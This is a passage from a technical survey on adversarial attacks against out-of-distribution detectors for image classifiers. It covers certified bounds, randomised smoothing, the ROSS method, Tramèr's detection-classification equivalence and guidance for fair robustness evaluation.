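The defences above rest on attacks that failed, and a better attack may succeed. A **certified** defence instead proves that no change up to a stated size can alter the decision. For a detector that accepts an input when its familiarity score $s$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the guarantee for an unfamiliar input $x$ has the form

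$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} s(x+\delta)\;\le\;U(x)\;<\;\tau,$$

where $U(x)$ is an upper limit that the defender can calculate. If $U(x)$ is below the threshold, no allowed change will get the input accepted.

One way to calculate such a limit is to track the range of every number through the network. The two-input network from the account of LOTS has the outputs $2x_1$ and $x_1+x_2$, and its target is (4, 4). The input (1, 1) starts 2.83 from the target. If an attacker can change each input by at most 0.1, both outputs stay between 1.8 and 2.2. Each is then at least 1.8 from its target, so the distance can't fall below about 2.55. A system that accepts only distances below 2 will reject every permitted version of this input. In a deep network, the ranges tend to widen at each layer until the limit is too loose to be useful, unless training keeps them narrow.

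**Randomised smoothing** avoids this layer-by-layer calculation. The system makes many copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, scores each copy and uses the median. Suppose an attacker changes the input by a Euclidean length of $r$. The noisy copies of the original and altered inputs form two overlapping clouds, and if $r$ is small compared with $\sigma$, a score that is rare in one cloud can't be common in the other. More exactly, the median for the altered input lies between two percentiles of the noisy scores for the original:

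$$q_{\Phi(-r/\sigma)}(x)\;\le\;\mathrm{median}(x+\delta)\;\le\;q_{\Phi(r/\sigma)}(x),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve and $q_p(x)$ is the score that a share $p$ of the original's noisy copies don't exceed.

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $r = 0.05$, $\Phi(r/\sigma) = \Phi(0.5)$ is 69%. If 69% of an unfamiliar image's noisy copies score 6 or less and the threshold is 7, no change of length $r$ can raise the median above the threshold. The guarantee holds for any network and any attack. But a change of length 0.05, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each value by only about a quarter of one brightness step. The system also has to estimate the percentile from a sample of noisy copies, so in practice the guarantee holds only with high probability.

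Robustness certificates for familiar images don't protect against attacks that start from unfamiliar ones. Sehwag and colleagues tested a classifier trained for provable robustness around handwritten digits. Attacks that started from digits reached a randomly chosen target class 0.6% of the time, compared with 72.1% for attacks of the same size that started from ImageNet images.

Certified detectors also cover only a minority of images, even on small benchmarks. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) cites a detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues whose guarantee covers 37% of CIFAR-10 test images when alterations are limited to 8/255. For those images, the detector labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within that limit.

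A certificate limits how far an attacker can move a score, but it doesn't correct a score that was already wrong. The dogs that a Mahalanobis detector confused with cats would still pass if its score were certified.

### Smoothing without a certificate

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, apply median smoothing to existing detectors. Their method, ROSS, scores 25 noisy copies of each input and calculates the median $m$ and the median absolute deviation $D$, the typical distance of the scores from $m$. They expect familiar inputs to have more stable scores, so they add a bonus for stability:

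$$S = \min(S_{95}, m) + \max(0,\, m - S_{95})\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{D}\right).$$

About 95% of familiar images have a median above $S_{95}$, and $\lambda$ is 0.05. If $S_{95}$ is 1.0 and the median is 1.2, an input with $D = 0.05$ gets a final score of 1.40, and one with $D = 0.5$ gets 1.22. The bonus applies only above $S_{95}$, so it can't change whether an input passes a threshold set at $S_{95}$. An attacker facing that threshold only has to raise the median and can ignore stability.

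In most attack tests, the strongest version used fDBD, which estimates how far an input's features lie from the boundaries between classes. The table shows the average share, across several datasets, of attacked unfamiliar images that each detector wrongly accepted when set to accept 95% of familiar images.

| Largest change per pixel value | CIFAR-10: fDBD | CIFAR-10: with ROSS | CIFAR-100: fDBD | CIFAR-100: with ROSS |
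|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 79.0% | 51.1% | 84.3% | 72.1% |
| 4/255 | 96.0% | 60.5% | 96.5% | 77.5% |
| 8/255 | 99.6% | 82.0% | 99.7% | 86.3% |

ROSS helps, but at 8/255 it caught only 18% of the attacked images on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. Without an attack, it caught about 60% on CIFAR-10. Stoica and colleagues also tested ROSS on ImageNet, but only without an attack.

More noise gives more protection but makes the detector worse on ordinary images. The next table shows this on CIFAR-10 for another version of ROSS, which uses GEN, a score calculated from the class probabilities.

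| Noise level $\sigma$ | AUC without an attack | AUC under attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 18.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 50.5% |

Stoica and colleagues chose 0.1 for their main tests. At the highest noise level, the attack makes little difference because the detector already performs close to chance.

ROSS has no certificate, and the percentile formula shows why one would be hard to get at these attack sizes. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 produces a change with a Euclidean length of 0.43, or 4.3 times the noise level. The upper limit on the median would then be a score that only about 7 noisy copies in a million exceed, and 25 copies are far too few to estimate it.

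The main attacks also targeted the underlying detector's score rather than ROSS itself. In a supplementary test at 4/255 with five noisy copies, Stoica and colleagues attacked ROSS directly, averaging over the noise, and found this less effective than the main attacks. They argue that such averaging helps only when the noise is much stronger. But an attacker can use whichever attack works better, so the weaker result adds little evidence that ROSS is safe. The adaptive attack may have been weaker only because its gradients were unreliable.

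The 25 copies add little processing time on small images because a graphics processor can process them together. The time per CIFAR-10 image rose from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds. On larger images or weaker hardware, the copies may not fit in one batch, and the added time could be much greater.

### Checking the input by other means

A defender can also keep the score unchanged and look for signs of tampering. In Bendale and Boult's example, OpenMax recognised an altered image of a hammerhead after a slight blur, presumably because the blur removed part of the attacker's change. A system could therefore blur every input and distrust any whose label changes.

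That example is a single picture, made without accounting for blurring. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, so an attacker can treat it as one more layer and compute gradients through it. For example, a blur that averages neighbouring pairs of pixels cancels a change of +1 and −1 but leaves a change of +1 and +1 intact, so an adaptive attack would favour the second kind.

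Adaptive attacks have defeated other checks that process the image. Sehwag and colleagues attacked feature squeezing, which includes reducing the number of colour levels, and MagNet, which also processes the input before judging it. Rounding colours gives no useful gradient, so they computed the attack using a smooth approximation instead. On CIFAR-10, up to 97.3% of their attacks from unfamiliar images reached the target class despite MagNet. Earlier work had evaded both detectors with attacks that started from familiar images.

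Checking several layers makes evasion harder, but adaptive attackers could still change the predictions of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors. *Deep Latent Defence* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) combines this idea with adversarial training. Small additional networks compress the features from several layers of an adversarially trained network, and a nearest-neighbour classifier checks the compressed features. An attacker would have to fool both the adversarially trained network and the classifier with the same change to the input.

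A second network can help if the attack works only on the first. Other networks usually didn't assign the guide image's label to Sabour and colleagues' altered images, so comparing two networks' labels would have caught many of them. But those images weren't designed to fool a second network, and an attacker who has both networks can target them together.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

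Researchers often turn to detection because it seems easier than classifying attacked images correctly. Tramèr proves that the two tasks are closely linked. He calls a detector robust on an image at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels the unaltered image correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within $\epsilon$. From any such detector, he builds a classifier that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ and never has to reject anything:

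1. Run the detector on the input, and return its label if it accepts.
2. If it rejects, search for an input within $\epsilon/2$ that it accepts, and return that input's label.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

To see why this works, suppose an unaltered cat image is at 0 on a number line and the detector is robust to a distance of 8, so it either answers "cat" or rejects every input between −8 and 8. An attacker moves the image to 4, and the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 0 to 8. The detector labels every input it accepts in this range "cat", and it accepts at least the original at 0, so the classifier returns "cat". The same argument works in any space where distances obey the triangle inequality.

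Conversely, Tramèr turns a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ into a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$ by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within $\epsilon/2$. Engstrom and colleagues' network for nine broad classes was 81.9% accurate under attacks of length 3.0. If no stronger attack exists, it would give a detector with 81.9% robust accuracy at length 6.0. But that detector would also reject some unaltered images, reducing ordinary accuracy from 92.4% to as little as 81.9%. The option to reject therefore protects against changes twice as large but has little other benefit.

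Tramèr uses the result to check published claims. Of 14 detectors, 12 had reported results that implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known. For example, he calculates that Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector would have at least 81% robust accuracy at 20/255, which implies a classifier with at least 81% at 10/255. The best known classifier reached 59%. For Feinman and colleagues' detector, the corresponding figures are at least 43% and 36%. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr thinks their claims are more likely to be wrong than to be a series of unnoticed breakthroughs.

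The proof doesn't rule out robust detection, and it doesn't account for computing time. Step 2 requires searching every image near the input, which is intractable for a deep network, so the classifier exists in theory but is too slow to run. A practical robust detector could therefore exist without a practical robust classifier. Tramèr thinks this possibility is unlikely to explain the published results, because robust classifiers seem to be limited more by training data than by computing power. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked *training* images.

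The theorem also covers only alterations of images from the classifier's own data, so it applies to OpenMax when someone alters a photograph of a known class, but not when the attack starts from random noise or an unknown class. It doesn't cover attacks such as printed eyeglasses either, if their size is measured by the area they cover, because that measure doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

### What a fair test requires

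A fair test of a defence must attack the score the system uses. For OpenMax, this means raising the target class's final probability until it passes the rejection threshold. For a smoothed detector, it means following the gradient of the smoothed score, averaged over enough noisy copies to be reliable. The starting images should include familiar photographs, unfamiliar ones and noise, because Sehwag and colleagues found large differences between them.

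The tester also needs to check that the attack works. An adaptive attack should do at least as well as a non-adaptive one, and it should almost always succeed when there is no limit on how much it can change the image. Sehwag and colleagues found a detector that still caught many images after they removed the limit. They suspected that the network's gradients were uninformative for their attack, so the result is weak evidence of how the detector would perform against a better one.

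Every success rate should be reported with the perturbation size and the share of unaltered images that the system rejects or mislabels. Tramèr recommends combining these into a single figure, the share of images on which the detector is robust, by his definition, at a stated $\epsilon$. This figure can't be calculated from an AUC alone.

The size of the allowed change also has to make sense for the images. One detector that Tramèr examined had apparently resisted adaptive attacks that changed handwritten digits by a Euclidean distance of up to 8.9. The average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class is much smaller, so an attacker could have replaced one genuine digit with another.
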